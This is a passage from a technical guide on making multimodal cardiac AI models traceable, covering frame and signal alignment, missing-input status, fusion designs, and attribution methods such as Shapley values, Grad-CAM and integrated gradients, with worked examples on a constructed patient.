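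Saving the 32 frames as a new clip can undo this. If the software copies the old Frame Time instead of changing it to 60 milliseconds, the 10th frame appears to fall at 0.18 seconds, which is 0.36 seconds too early, or almost half a heartbeat. Under DICOM, Frame Time may need to change when a new clip skips frames, and an irregular selection needs a Frame Time Vector, which lists the individual gaps between frames. Numbering causes smaller errors. DICOM frame numbers start at 1, while most programming languages count from 0, so an off-by-one error in the model's numbering moves the pointer by three source frames.

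The ECG and the X-ray need the same kind of arithmetic. Suppose that the software crops the ECG to 8 seconds and halves its sampling rate, and that it cuts a square from the X-ray and shrinks it tenfold:

| Input | Settings in the map | Position in the model's input | Position in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 32 frames, every third, from frame 1 | Frame 10 | Frame 28, at 0.54 s |
| ECG | 8 s starting at 1.0 s; 500 reduced to 250 samples a second | Sample 886 | Sample 2,271, at 4.54 s |
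| Chest X-ray | 2,240-pixel square, 130 pixels from the left edge and 80 from the top; shrunk to 224 | 90 to 150 across, 100 to 170 down | 1,030 to 1,630 across, 1,080 to 1,780 down |

The loop began 4 seconds into the ECG, so frame 28 also falls at 4.54 seconds on the ECG's time axis. The ultrasound and ECG pointers in the table therefore refer to the same instant.

Resampling usually blends neighbouring samples, so an ECG pointer should cover a short interval instead of a single sample. The pointer's time also depends on the true sampling rate, because many file formats store no time for each sample and software has to calculate it by counting samples. Goodwin and colleagues note that a stated rate of 500 samples a second may mean anything from 499.5 to 500.5. The resulting error is at most 10 milliseconds over the 10-second ECG, but could exceed 3 seconds over an hour of arterial pressure.

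Filters that remove noise from a signal can also delay it. Goodwin and colleagues cite a patient monitor that displayed arterial pressure 900 milliseconds late and the pulse signal from a light sensor 1,400 milliseconds late, so two waveforms on the same screen were half a second apart. The map should name each filter, including those inside the device, and give its delay if known. MIMIC-IV is a partial example. PhysioNet's *machine measurements data dictionary* lists the ECG cart, its bandwidth and its filter setting among the fields for each recording.

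View selection comes before all of these steps. The constructed patient has one loop, but a real examination has dozens. A labelled set on PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, contains 29,196 ultrasound recordings from 717 examinations, or about 41 per examination. If software selects a recording by its camera angle, the map should record the chosen file, the view the software assigned to it, the confidence of that classification and the files not chosen, so that a reviewer can check whether a better view existed.

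### Missing inputs

Many models require an array of fixed size for every modality. When the X-ray is missing, the software may fill its place with zeros or an average image, and the model returns a probability as usual. The number gives no sign that an input was absent. The map should therefore list every input the model expects and give each one a status:

- received;
- never recorded, for example because nobody ordered an X-ray;
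- recorded but rejected, with the reason, such as a loose ECG lead;
- present in the archive but lost in transfer or loading;
- replaced, with a description of what the model received instead.

An input can have more than one status, since the software may fail to load it and then replace it. The cause of a missing input matters to an investigator, because a rerun might correct a loading failure but can't supply an X-ray that nobody took. Each ECG lead needs its own entry, since one flat lead among twelve can go unnoticed.

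### Failures and how they show

Some faults are obvious once somebody plots the data, while others leave a perfectly ordinary-looking case.

| Failure | How it shows | What to check or save |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped frames | A heart wall jumps between frames and seems to move too fast | Frame count × Frame Time against the recorded duration |
| Variable frame rate | The video slides further from the ECG as the recording goes on | The actual time of each frame |
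| Clock reset during a recording | Timestamps jump while the waveform continues smoothly | Time and size of each reset |
| Silently missing modality | The output looks normal, but the input array is blank or the same for many patients | A status for every expected input |
| Missing time | An unlikely number of recordings at midnight, because software has read a blank as zero | An explicit "time unknown" |
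| Mismatched date shifts | Recordings in an impossible order, or nothing visible at all | The interval, calculated before the shift |

In *A technical note on variable inter-frame interval*, Miguez, Hodson-Tole and colleagues (2017) measured the first two failures by filming calf muscle and timing the frames of two ultrasound machines. One machine displayed a steady rate of 82 frames a second, but about 7% of its frames came at around 62.5. When the researchers assumed a constant rate, the timing was off by 49 milliseconds after 5 seconds and by more than 300 after 40. By then, the muscle seemed to twitch before the electrical pulse that made it twitch. They corrected the error by using the individual frame times in the manufacturer's file. In a 2-second loop, the same fault would probably shift the timing by about one frame, so it matters mainly in long recordings.

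The other machine sent out ultrasound pulses at a constant rate but ran out of memory and lost frames. Miguez and colleagues point out that a lost frame doubles the apparent movement between its neighbours, which in a heart scan could make a weak wall look stronger. Comparing a loop's expected duration with its recorded duration catches many such losses. The constructed loop has 100 frames at 20-millisecond intervals, so it should last 2 seconds, and a recorded duration of 2.1 seconds would suggest that about five frames are missing. Some newer DICOM image formats avoid the problem by storing an acquisition time for every frame (DICOM, 2019).

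De-identification causes problems mainly for developers, who often test a trace on research copies of patient data. The people who prepare these copies shift the dates to protect privacy. For the ECGs in MIMIC-IV, PhysioNet states that the shift preserves the relative times of each patient's records, and *MIMIC-IV-Echo* applies the same scheme to its ultrasound measurements, so the interval between a patient's ECG and ultrasound can still be correct. But a hospital that de-identifies its ECG and ultrasound archives with separate tools may shift their dates by different amounts. Somebody will notice if the ECG then seems to come 20 years after the ultrasound, but a false interval of 9 days instead of 2 looks normal. The safest course is to calculate the interval and store it as a separate number before anyone shifts the dates.

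## Choosing a model design that can be traced

A processing map leads from frame 10 of the model's input back to frame 28 of the loop, but it can't show whether that frame had anything to do with the 0.82. Whether any trace can show this depends largely on the model's design. Some designs calculate the output from parts that a reviewer can inspect, while others mix all the recordings inside one network. Developers have four main options, and they can combine them:

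| Design | How it reaches the output | What a reviewer can check | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion by addition | Adds one score per modality | The exact contribution of each modality | Findings that matter only in combination |
| Joint fusion | One network combines all embeddings | How the output changes without an input | An exact split by modality |
| Measurement first | Calculates the conclusion from contours, intervals or named findings | Each measurement, against the recording | Information that nobody named, and cases that software can't measure |
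| Evidence selection | Searches for a small set of inputs that reproduces the output | The selected inputs | A little accuracy, and sight of the evidence left out |

### Late fusion by adding scores

Late fusion is easiest to trace if the step that combines the models' results is a sum. Probabilities are awkward to add because the total can exceed 1, so the software adds log-odds instead. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, positive above that and negative below. For the constructed patient, the sum is:

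−1.4 (bias) + 1.9 (video) + 0.8 (ECG) + 0.2 (X-ray) = 1.5

Converting 1.5 back into a probability gives 1/(1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82. The bias of −1.4 is the starting point before any recording is counted, and it corresponds to the base rate of 0.20. The video term multiplies the odds by 6.7, the ECG term by 2.2 and the X-ray term by 1.2. Together they multiply the odds by 18, which raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.82.

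A reviewer can redo this calculation by hand. Without the video's 1.9, the sum is −0.4 and the probability is 0.40. The probability is 0.67 without the ECG and 0.79 without the X-ray. The drops are 42, 15 and 3 percentage points, which add up to 60, but the recordings together raised the probability by 62 points. The contributions add up exactly only in log-odds, so the screen should show them as log-odds or as multipliers of the odds.

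*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) uses this design to predict which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. One network reads 48 hours of vital signs, and another reads the clinical notes. A logistic regression then adds their logits, with a learned weight for each. On 2,448 test cases, the combination reached an AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.876 for the best single model. If one input is missing, the system uses the calibrated probability from the other. Developers can also upgrade one network without retraining the other.

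The split is exact only as a description of one particular model. If the ECG and the ultrasound both reflect the same damaged heart wall, training could give most of the weight to either, so two equally accurate models could have different splits. The +0.8 also doesn't show which heartbeat raised the odds.

A model labelled "late fusion" doesn't always keep each input's contribution separate either. *TREAT-Net* (2025), which predicts treatment for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle), averages two logits. One comes from patient records alone, and the other comes from features that already combine the records with ultrasound video. The records therefore affect both logits, and neither logit isolates the video's contribution.

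An additive model works badly when one finding changes the meaning of another. Thick heart walls often produce large voltages on the ECG, but thick walls with small voltages suggest amyloidosis, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. An additive model has to give small voltages the same weight whether the walls are thick or thin, so it can't represent this pattern properly. *BioSync* (2026), a paper on wearable sensors, calls such information synergistic, meaning that it is present in the signals together but not in any one alone.

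*Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) includes an extreme example. Hessel and Lee generated pairs of number lists to stand for an image and a text, and made the correct answer depend on whether the two lists pointed in broadly the same direction. An additive model got 52.8% of the answers right, barely better than guessing, while a neural network that could combine the lists got 99.0%.

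### Joint fusion

Joint fusion is a form of intermediate fusion. According to *Trimodal Deep Learning for Glioma Survival Prediction* (2026), it trains all the encoders together on the final task, so they learn features suited to the combination. But papers use these terms differently. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) describes MedFuse, a network that joins the embeddings of X-rays and patient records, as early fusion, while other papers call it joint fusion. A hospital that wants to know what it can trace should therefore ask where the model combines the data streams.

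A joint network can learn the amyloidosis pattern, but it has no exact split by modality. Suppose that the constructed sum had an extra term for a combination:

−1.4 + 1.6 (video) + 0.6 (ECG) + 0.2 (X-ray) + 0.5 (video and ECG together) = 1.5

The 0.5 disappears if either the video or the ECG is missing. Counting it in full for both would make the contributions exceed the total. Shapley values, a common attribution method, by convention give half to each. If the developer knows which combination matters, the software can show the reviewer the 0.5 on a separate line. A joint network may have learned a great many combinations, and there is no list of them.

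How much an input appears to help a model can depend on which other inputs the model has. In *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, Hooman, Larson and Wu (2026) trained a network to predict intensive-care deaths from measurements (vital signs and laboratory values), clinical notes and chest X-rays, then hid some of these inputs from the finished model. Adding the X-rays lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.70 when the model had only the measurements, but raised it from 0.74 to 0.80 when the model also had the notes. Part of this difference is probably due to the test itself, since the network had never trained with inputs missing.

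Hooman and colleagues also compared five fusion methods using the same encoders and training data. Simple joint fusion, which averages the embeddings, reached an AUC of 0.70 for mortality, and late fusion reached 0.72. Two networks with more elaborate designs reached 0.75 and 0.77. Their own network reached 0.80, using ten separate routes: one for each modality, six for ordered pairs and one for all three together. So joining the streams early didn't improve prediction by itself. Their network also gives each route a weight, which makes it easier to inspect than ordinary joint fusion. But the three-way route received the largest weight, which doesn't help a doctor decide which recording to open. The weights also don't show whether a route raised or lowered the predicted risk.

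Other comparisons are mixed. LAMAE gained only 0.011 in AUC from exchanging information between recordings. *Cross-modal ultra-scale learning with tri-modalities of renal biopsy images* (2025) reports that combining features generally beat late fusion in diagnosing kidney disease. But its late fusion was a majority vote, which ignores how confident each model was, so a sum of logits might have come closer. In *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026), a network that learned how much to rely on records and X-rays outperformed both single-input models and a second fusion network. This rules out a single-input model as the best choice there, but is little evidence for or against late fusion. *Imaging-anchored multiomics in cardiovascular disease* (2026) recommends late fusion when inputs are often missing or when good single-modality models already exist, and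 adds that it simplifies regulatory adoption.

A developer can measure how much a particular model's accuracy depends on interactions between its inputs. Hessel and Lee propose EMAP, which runs a trained model on mismatched inputs, such as one person's image with another person's text, and averages the results to find the additive model closest to the original. On seven tasks with social-media posts, the additive version was often about as accurate as the full model, even where the full model had beaten simpler ones. On two sets of questions about images, designed to require both inputs, the additive version was much less accurate than the full model, at 40.5% compared with 70.3% on one set and 41.0% compared with 60.3% on the other.

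The check could come out either way for a clinical model, so it is worth running before the developer gives up an exact split. It takes 250,000 runs for 500 patients and two modalities. A third modality would raise that to 125 million, so the developer would have to use a sample.

### Measurement first

A sum of scores shows how much the ultrasound mattered, but it gives a cardiologist nothing to verify about the heart. The +1.9 could come from a network that turns pixels directly into a score. In a measurement-first design, the software outlines, times or names something in the recording, then calculates its conclusion from that.

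For the constructed loop, the software outlines the inside of the left ventricle in source frame 10, when it is fullest, and in source frame 28, when it is emptiest. From the outlines, it estimates volumes of 150 and 90 millilitres. The ejection fraction is then:

(150 − 90) / 150 = 40%

The ejection fraction is below 50%, so the software reports reduced pumping function. A cardiologist can open frame 28 and check whether the outline follows the wall. If the outline is too wide and correcting it reduces the volume to 72 millilitres, the ejection fraction rises to 52% and the conclusion reverses. The software can similarly measure the duration of a wave on the ECG and the width of the heart relative to the chest on the X-ray.

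Heo, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, contrast this with models that predict a disease directly from raw video. Those models give the clinician no contour or Doppler envelope (the outline of blood-flow speeds that doctors use to judge a narrowed valve) to verify. They point out that a heatmap drawn afterwards may show where the model was sensitive, but it still gives the cardiologist no measurement to correct. Their list of things a clinician can inspect also includes the camera view, image quality, confidence scores and explicit warnings when the analysis fails.

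Measurement-first software already exists. *Integrating Heterogeneous Echocardiography AI Outputs in Language Space* (2026) describes an earlier pipeline that identifies the view, outlines the heart, measures it and then detects disease. The paper's own system instead uses a language model to combine the results of several ultrasound models. With this design, a reviewer can still check the individual results but can't recalculate the conclusion with a formula.

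The software's measurements can compare well with those made by people. Heo and colleagues review a validation on 602 examinations in which software measured 23 quantities and disagreed less with any one human reader than three readers disagreed among themselves. In a randomised trial, cardiologists substantially changed the initial ejection fraction in 16.8% of the examinations assessed by AI and 27.2% of those assessed by sonographers.

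It is less clear whether taking measurements first makes the final diagnosis less accurate, because the review cites no direct comparison on the same patients. For severe narrowing of the aortic valve, PanEcho, which works from video without outlining anything, reached AUCs of 0.98 and 1.00. A system that adds automated measurements, including Doppler flow, reached 0.97 to 0.99. These figures don't suggest a large loss of accuracy, but the second system also includes a learned severity index, so its accuracy doesn't come from its measurements alone.

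A chain of measurements can also show where a conclusion is weak. Heo and colleagues describe a system that first grades fluid and thickening around the heart, then adds flow measurements to judge whether these impair heart function. On patients from other hospitals, it reached an AUC of 0.95 to 0.98 for the amount of fluid but only 0.76 for the effect on heart function, so a reviewer could accept the fluid grade and still question the judgement about function.

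The main drawback may be that the software can't measure every patient. In a study of handheld ultrasound, an automated system could report an ejection fraction for only 61% of scans. A model that always returns a probability seems more useful for the other 39%, but the doctor has less reason to trust it there. Measurements also vary between products. One comparison of commercial systems found significant differences in six of ten quantities, so the trace should record which software made each measurement.

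### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Many useful findings, such as "enlarged heart" or "weak front wall", are not measurements in millilitres or milliseconds. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts like these and then calculates the conclusion from them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines such a model as one whose output depends on the input only through the predicted concepts. If a concept is wrong, a reviewer can correct it and see whether the conclusion changes.

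In practice, information can leak past the concepts. The model usually predicts each concept as a number such as 0.81, and this number can encode more than whether the concept is present. Suppose staff use a portable machine to X-ray the sickest patients in bed. For two equally enlarged hearts, the model might give 0.87 for the one X-rayed on the portable machine and 0.81 for the other, and its final step could learn to use the difference. The screen would show "enlarged heart" for both patients, although the conclusion depended partly on which machine took the X-ray.

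*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, a hard bottleneck, which converts each concept to yes or no before the final step. Both patients would then get the same "yes". But the conversion discards useful detail, because a slightly enlarged heart counts as much as a huge one. It also doesn't stop leakage entirely, since the portable machine could still change the answer for a borderline heart from "no" to "yes".

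In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and Chakraborti (2025) measure leakage with two scores. One measures extra information about the final answer, and the other measures information that one concept carries about another. They report that the scores strongly predict how a model behaves when somebody corrects its concepts. A developer could therefore use them to check before release whether a cardiologist's corrections will work as expected.

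*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes that leakage makes a model less interpretable. It tests a model whose bottleneck holds 500 unnamed values beside 22 named concepts, and finds that it scores no worse on the usual measures. The paper argues that when the named concepts are too few for the task, it is unclear what critics of leakage mean by interpretability. For a clinical trace, a fairly simple definition is that a reviewer can get from the items on the screen to the conclusion, which she can't do with 500 unnamed values in between. The paper has a point about incomplete concept lists, though, because a strict bottleneck can't use a finding that nobody thought to name.

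### Evidence selection with Tree-of-Evidence

The remaining design keeps the model's prediction and looks for a small part of the input that reproduces it. Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Evidence*, apply this to intensive-care patients. The evidence units are 24 hourly windows of vital signs and laboratory values, together with chunks of radiology reports about three sentences long. The method has these steps:

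1. Train one predictor on the hourly windows and another on the report chunks, each with all of its units present. The model adds their two logits, so this is late fusion.
2. Freeze the predictors and train a selector for each. A selector is a small network that scores every unit by how useful it is to the predictor.
3. Apply a hard top-*k* mask. The *k* units with the highest scores get a 1, and the others get a 0, which removes them completely. With ordinary attention weights, a unit at 0.01 would still have some influence.
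4. For each patient, run a beam search. Starting with no units, the software tries adding each candidate, keeps the eight best sets and extends each of those by one more unit.
5. Stop when a set passes fixed thresholds, or after ten rounds.

The method uses a beam search because the units with the highest individual scores don't always make the best set. With 24 windows and 20 chunks, there are nearly 1.1 million possible sets of five, and the beam search reaches five units after trying about 1,400 sets. Nnamdi and colleagues give the example of a report of fluid in the lungs that changes the meaning of a fall in blood oxygen. But their model can't represent that combination because it adds the logits of reports and vital signs, so the search can find combinations only within one stream.

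The software ranks the sets with this formula:

score = C + λS − μK

C is the probability that the selected units alone give to the full model's predicted class. S is 1 minus the gap between the full model's probability and the probability from the selected units. K is the number of units. The weights λ (default 1) and μ (default 0.05) set how much stability and brevity count.

Suppose that the constructed model had evidence units of this kind. Its full probability is 0.82. One set of three units gives 0.78, and another set of six gives 0.81. With λ = 1, the scores are:

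| Set | C | S | K | Score at μ = 0.03 | Score at μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three units | 0.78 | 0.96 | 3 | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| Six units | 0.81 | 0.99 | 6 | 1.62 | 1.74 |

The smaller set scores higher at μ = 0.03 and the larger at μ = 0.01. They tie at μ = 0.02 because the larger set's three extra units add 0.06 to C + S, or 0.02 each. The developer chooses μ, which has no medically determined value, and that choice partly determines how much evidence the doctor sees.

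In the published algorithm, all sets in a round have the same number of units, so μ can't affect which one is chosen. To get the trade-off in the table, the software would have to keep the best set from every round and compare them at the end. Also, at λ = 1 the score doesn't penalise a set that overshoots. A set that gives 0.95 scores 0.95 + 0.87 = 1.82 before the penalty for its units, the same as a set that gives 0.82. A developer who wants the evidence to match the model's confidence should set λ above 1.

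The main test used 74,829 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, including 11,179 for testing. For predicting death in hospital, the full model had an AUC of 0.806, and using only five units gave 0.800. The probability predicted from those five units differed from the full model's by 0.040 on average. When the five units with the highest selector scores were used instead, the average difference was 0.081.

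Nnamdi and colleagues also compared Tree-of-Evidence with LIME and SHAP, attribution methods that score inputs after the prediction. With a single unit, the average gap was 0.096 for Tree-of-Evidence, 0.123 for SHAP and 0.229 for LIME. With five units, SHAP was just as good as Tree-of-Evidence, and with ten it was better, at 0.024 against 0.035. Tree-of-Evidence therefore beats SHAP only on very short lists, though these are what a busy doctor needs.

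A hard concept bottleneck with 24 clinical concepts reached an AUC of 0.775, about 0.03 below the full model. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on how well a model finds the few patients who die, was 0.349, higher than the 0.310 for five selected units. Which design loses more accuracy therefore depends on the measure.

The results were only partly replicated on other datasets. On eICU, a dataset from 208 US hospitals, five units ranked patients almost as well as the full model (AUC 0.808 against 0.822), but their probabilities for individual patients differed from the full model's by an average of 0.124, three times the gap on MIMIC-IV. A test on faults in computer systems gave a similar gap of 0.106.

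The search may also help to flag doubtful predictions. On MIMIC-IV, it ran through all its rounds without reaching the thresholds in 30.2% of false alarms, but only 7.2% of correct high-risk predictions. Part of this difference may reflect the model's confidence. The thresholds are 0.9, so for a patient with a full probability of 0.82, even a set that reproduces the output perfectly doesn't stop the search. A hospital should check whether the flag adds information beyond the probability.

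One patient died although the model had predicted a low risk. The selected evidence showed that the model had relied on stable oxygen levels and had not used a persistently low consciousness score. A language model given the same case predicted a high risk, and its explanation included the consciousness score. That explanation was plausible but did not reflect how the original model had reached its prediction.

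The method's most serious limitation for AI that combines video, waveforms and images is that it searches only hourly windows and report chunks. The chest X-ray enters as a list of labels, and the ECG as measurements from the recording machine. Both predictors receive these as fixed context that the search can't remove, so the model still has them when every window and chunk is masked. A single hourly window may therefore seem to explain a prediction that depends heavily on the ECG. The method can't trace a prediction to a region of the X-ray or a heartbeat, and it doesn't include ultrasound video.

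### A design for the constructed model

The ejection fraction has an accepted formula, so the ultrasound part of the model should first take the measurements that formula needs and show the outlines it used. The ECG and the X-ray can't provide those measurements, but a separate network for each can produce a term in a sum. An evidence search could then go through the beats within the ECG network, if the developer trains selectors on beats and makes the signal itself searchable.

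The developer should also train a joint network on the same patients as a benchmark. If it beats the sum by more than a preset margin, such as 0.02 in AUC, the sum is probably missing a combination, and a cardiologist may be able to suggest which one to add as a separate line. If the gap remains and is large enough to affect patients, the joint network is the better choice, but the screen should then label any split between video, ECG and X-ray as an estimate.

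## Attributing an output to modalities, frames, beats and regions

A joint network doesn't calculate a separate term for each recording, so a developer has to estimate the contributions after training. The developer first divides the rise from 0.20 to 0.82 among the ultrasound, the ECG and the X-ray, then estimates which frames, beats or regions within each recording account for its share.

### Shapley values between modalities

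Suppose that a joint network replaces the sum of scores in the constructed case. The developer runs it with every combination of recordings and puts neutral data in place of the others. The eight results show that the effect of adding the video depends on what the network already has:

| Already present | Without video | With video | Gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1/3 |
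| ECG | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 1/6 |
| X-ray | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 1/6 |
| ECG and X-ray | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value is a weighted average of these gains. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff between players, and here the players are modalities. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives the formula for modality *j* out of *p*:

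φ(*j*) = Σ [ |S|! × (*p* − |S| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ v(S with *j*) − v(S) ]

S ranges over every set of modalities other than *j*, including the empty set. |S| is the number of modalities in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those modalities. The weight is the probability that exactly the modalities in S come before *j* when all the modalities are put in random order.

The video's share is 0.373. The same calculation gives 0.183 for the ECG and 0.063 for the X-ray, and the three shares add up to the full rise of 0.62. Removing one recording at a time from the full set gives drops of 0.36, 0.18 and 0.04, which add up to only 0.58.

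Researchers often use a model's accuracy across a whole dataset as the Shapley value function, v, but the resulting attributions don't explain an individual patient's result. *MM-SHAP* (2022) argues for measuring how much each input contributes to the output instead, whether or not the output is correct. A trace needs these output-based attributions because an investigator may have to explain an incorrect score of 0.82.

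The gains in the table differ because the recordings interact. *Lluna* (2026), a paper on models that have to cope with missing modalities, measures how far a pair departs from a plain sum. With three modalities, it does this once without the third and once with it, then averages the two. For the video and the ECG:

- without the X-ray: 0.78 − 0.60 − 0.40 + 0.20 = −0.02
- with the X-ray: 0.82 − 0.64 − 0.46 + 0.30 = +0.02

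The video and the ECG interact in both halves, but in opposite directions, so the average of 0 could be mistaken for no interaction. The developer should therefore save the number from each half. The averages for the other pairs are −0.04 for the video and the X-ray and −0.02 for the ECG and the X-ray. A negative value means that two recordings partly repeat each other, as an ultrasound and an X-ray would if both showed the same enlarged heart.

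Some of this interaction comes from working in probabilities. The additive model in the previous section has no interaction in log-odds, but applying the same formula to its probabilities gives −0.02 for the video and the ECG when the X-ray is present. A developer should use log-odds to find combinations that the network has learned.

### The baseline problem

To run the model "without the X-ray", the software has to put something else in its place. That replacement is the baseline, and the result depends on it. With the ultrasound and the ECG unchanged, the constructed model might respond as follows:

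| In place of the X-ray | Probability | Apparent effect of the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all training images | 0.78 | +0.04 |
| Black image | 0.70 | +0.12 |
| X-ray of a patient with a normal heart | 0.76 | +0.06 |
| X-ray of a patient with a larger heart | 0.84 | −0.02 |

None of these is the true effect, because each measures something different. The black image shows what would happen if the software loaded an empty file. It can also be so unlike the training data that the network's output means little. Khan, Islam and Iqbal (2026) note this limitation of their own test in *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier*, since their model had never received an all-zero input in training. An average image does not show any real patient's chest. Another patient's X-ray is realistic, but it can contradict the rest of the data, for example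 by pairing a small chest with a large heart. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) therefore separates methods that delete a modality from those that replace it with misleading data.

The most defensible baseline for the constructed case is to substitute recordings from many other patients, say 100, and average the model's outputs. When all three recordings are replaced, this gives the model's average prediction, which should be close to the base rate of 0.20 if the model is well calibrated. A fixed filler could produce any starting value. The trace should record the baseline next to the shares, and a second baseline is worth running to see how much the shares change.

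The baseline matters even more when a recording is actually missing. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied a model that predicts who among 307 people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The model used six modalities, with the scans entered as measurements instead of pixels. Kamalov hid up to four modalities, filled the gaps in five ways and calculated exact Shapley values. He calls credit assigned to a hidden modality "phantom attribution".

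Phantom attribution, the share of total attribution given to data the model never had, was exactly 0 when the software used average values both to fill the gaps and as the baseline. This was an artefact, because replacing an average with the same average changes nothing. With other participants as the baseline, the same way of filling gaps produced 17.8% phantom attribution. The lowest figure with that baseline was 11.7%, achieved by adding a flag for missing modalities. With all four modalities hidden, phantom attribution ranged from 28% to 45%. The five methods had similar AUCs, from 0.881 to 0.897, so accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

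The filler that replaces an absent modality affects the output, and a non-zero score describes this effect correctly. Kamalov's view that a faithful attribution gives an absent modality no credit is therefore debatable. The score becomes false when the screen presents it as evidence about the patient. If nobody had X-rayed the constructed patient, "X-ray: +0.02" would refer to an examination that never took place. The software should take each input's status from the processing map and label such a score "effect of the substitute for a missing X-ray".

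### When one modality dominates

A model can take in several modalities and use only one. Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, looked for this in medical models by masking small parts of each input, one at a time. For modality *i*, they add up the absolute changes in the output, average them over all patients to get *d*(*i*), and divide by the total:

share of *i* = *d*(*i*) / [*d*(1) + … + *d*(*n*)]

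On 377 test pairs of chest X-rays and written reports, the image's share was 0.59 in one network and 0.02 in another. The two networks relied on the image to very different degrees, yet their AUCs were similar, at 0.892 and 0.904. A network given only the text did better than either, at 0.921, which is unsurprising because a radiologist had already examined the X-ray to write the report. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) says research on models that combine text and images consistently finds that text dominates.

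A model can also fail to use a modality that contains useful information. Gapp and colleagues trained a network on CT tumour outlines and patient records to predict when head-and-neck cancer would return, and the image's share of the output was 0.00. The network scored 0.605 on the c-index, which is similar to AUC but measures how well a model ranks patients by when they relapse. The same type of image network scored 0.678 by itself.

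Khan and colleagues show how such a failure can arise during training. Their heart-sound model has one branch for the waveform and another for its spectrogram, an image of the frequencies over time. The spectrogram branch has 72% of the parameters, but zeroing its input changed the AUC on held-out recordings by only 0.00005. The same branch reached an AUC of 0.930 when trained alone, but scored 0.487, no better than guessing, in the joint model with the waveform zeroed. In a smaller run, replacing the zeros with average features or features from other recordings gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on the choice of baseline.

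Starting joint training from separately trained branches largely restored the use of the unused branch. Early in ordinary training, the waveform branch's weights had changed several times faster than the other branch's, which fits the idea that one branch learns first and leaves little error for the other to correct. However, both inputs came from the same recording, and the full pattern appeared on only one of three datasets. Khan and colleagues also caution that an unchanged AUC doesn't prove that a branch has no effect on predictions for individual patients.

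*Loud or Silent?* (Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test to the constructed case, using combined ultrasound and ECG embeddings to estimate ejection fraction. On 245 test examinations, the average error was 10.3 percentage points with both inputs, 18.6 without the ultrasound and 15.1 without the ECG, which suggests that the model used both. But removing the ECG hardly changed how well the model ranked patients. The AUC for an ejection fraction of 40% or less fell only from 0.766 to 0.750, so the blank input may simply have shifted most of the estimates in the same direction. The results come from a single run, and the average error with both inputs is about twice EchoPrime's.

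Bui and colleagues also examine whether anyone would notice the errors caused by removing an input. They call an error silent if the wrong estimate lies far from the decision threshold, where it attracts no attention. On artificial data in which they had made the ultrasound much more informative, about 31% of the errors caused by removing it were silent, compared with 32% for the ECG. An input's importance therefore doesn't show how noticeable its loss would be.

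The training objective can also influence how credit is split between modalities. *Multimodal deep learning model for enhanced early detection of aortic stenosis* (Nagai, Nishimori and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that detects a narrowed heart valve by adding a score from the ECG to a score from the chest X-ray. During training, a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the two scores pushes them together. An equal split between the ECG and the X-ray may therefore reflect the penalty more than the patient's data, and a reviewer who sees one should know that the developer built in this preference.

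### Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion

Once a recording has a share of the output, the next step is to find which parts of it matter. The Shapley formula could in principle treat every part as a player, but the constructed model receives 32 frames and 10 heartbeats, which alone make about 4.4 trillion combinations, so software has to sample them. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) adds that a modality with many parts can look too important because many tiny values add up. This is a good reason to compare whole modalities first and then use a method that needs less computation within each one.

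**Grad-CAM** produces heatmaps for convolutional networks, which pass small pattern detectors over an image. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, that record where the network found each pattern. Grad-CAM works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the output score *y* with respect to every cell of every feature map, meaning how fast *y* would change if that cell's value rose slightly.
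2. For each map *k*, average the gradients over all its cells to get a weight *w*(*k*).
3. At each position, multiply each map's value by its weight and add the results.
4. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the grid to the size of the image.

As a formula, with *A*(*k*) for the value of map *k*:

heat at a position = max(0, Σ *w*(*k*) × *A*(*k*) at that position)

Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.3. Where their values are 2 and 1, the heat is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. Where their values are 0.2 and 1.5, the total is 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35, which is set to 0, so the heatmap does not show evidence against the finding. The averaging in step 2 can also highlight a region where a pattern is present but the score is not sensitive to it.

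Grad-CAM maps look sharper than they are. If the last layer is a 7 × 7 grid, each cell is 32 pixels wide on the 224-pixel input, or 320 pixels wide on the original X-ray in the constructed case. The smooth colours between cell centres come from stretching the grid to fit the image and add no detail.

**Integrated gradients** gives every pixel or sample its own score. It addresses a weakness of ordinary gradients, which can be close to zero when the model is already certain, even for the input that made it certain. The software moves gradually from a baseline *b* to the real input *x* and averages the gradient along the way:

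score of *i* = (*x*(*i*) − *b*(*i*)) × average gradient of F with respect to *i* between *b* and *x*

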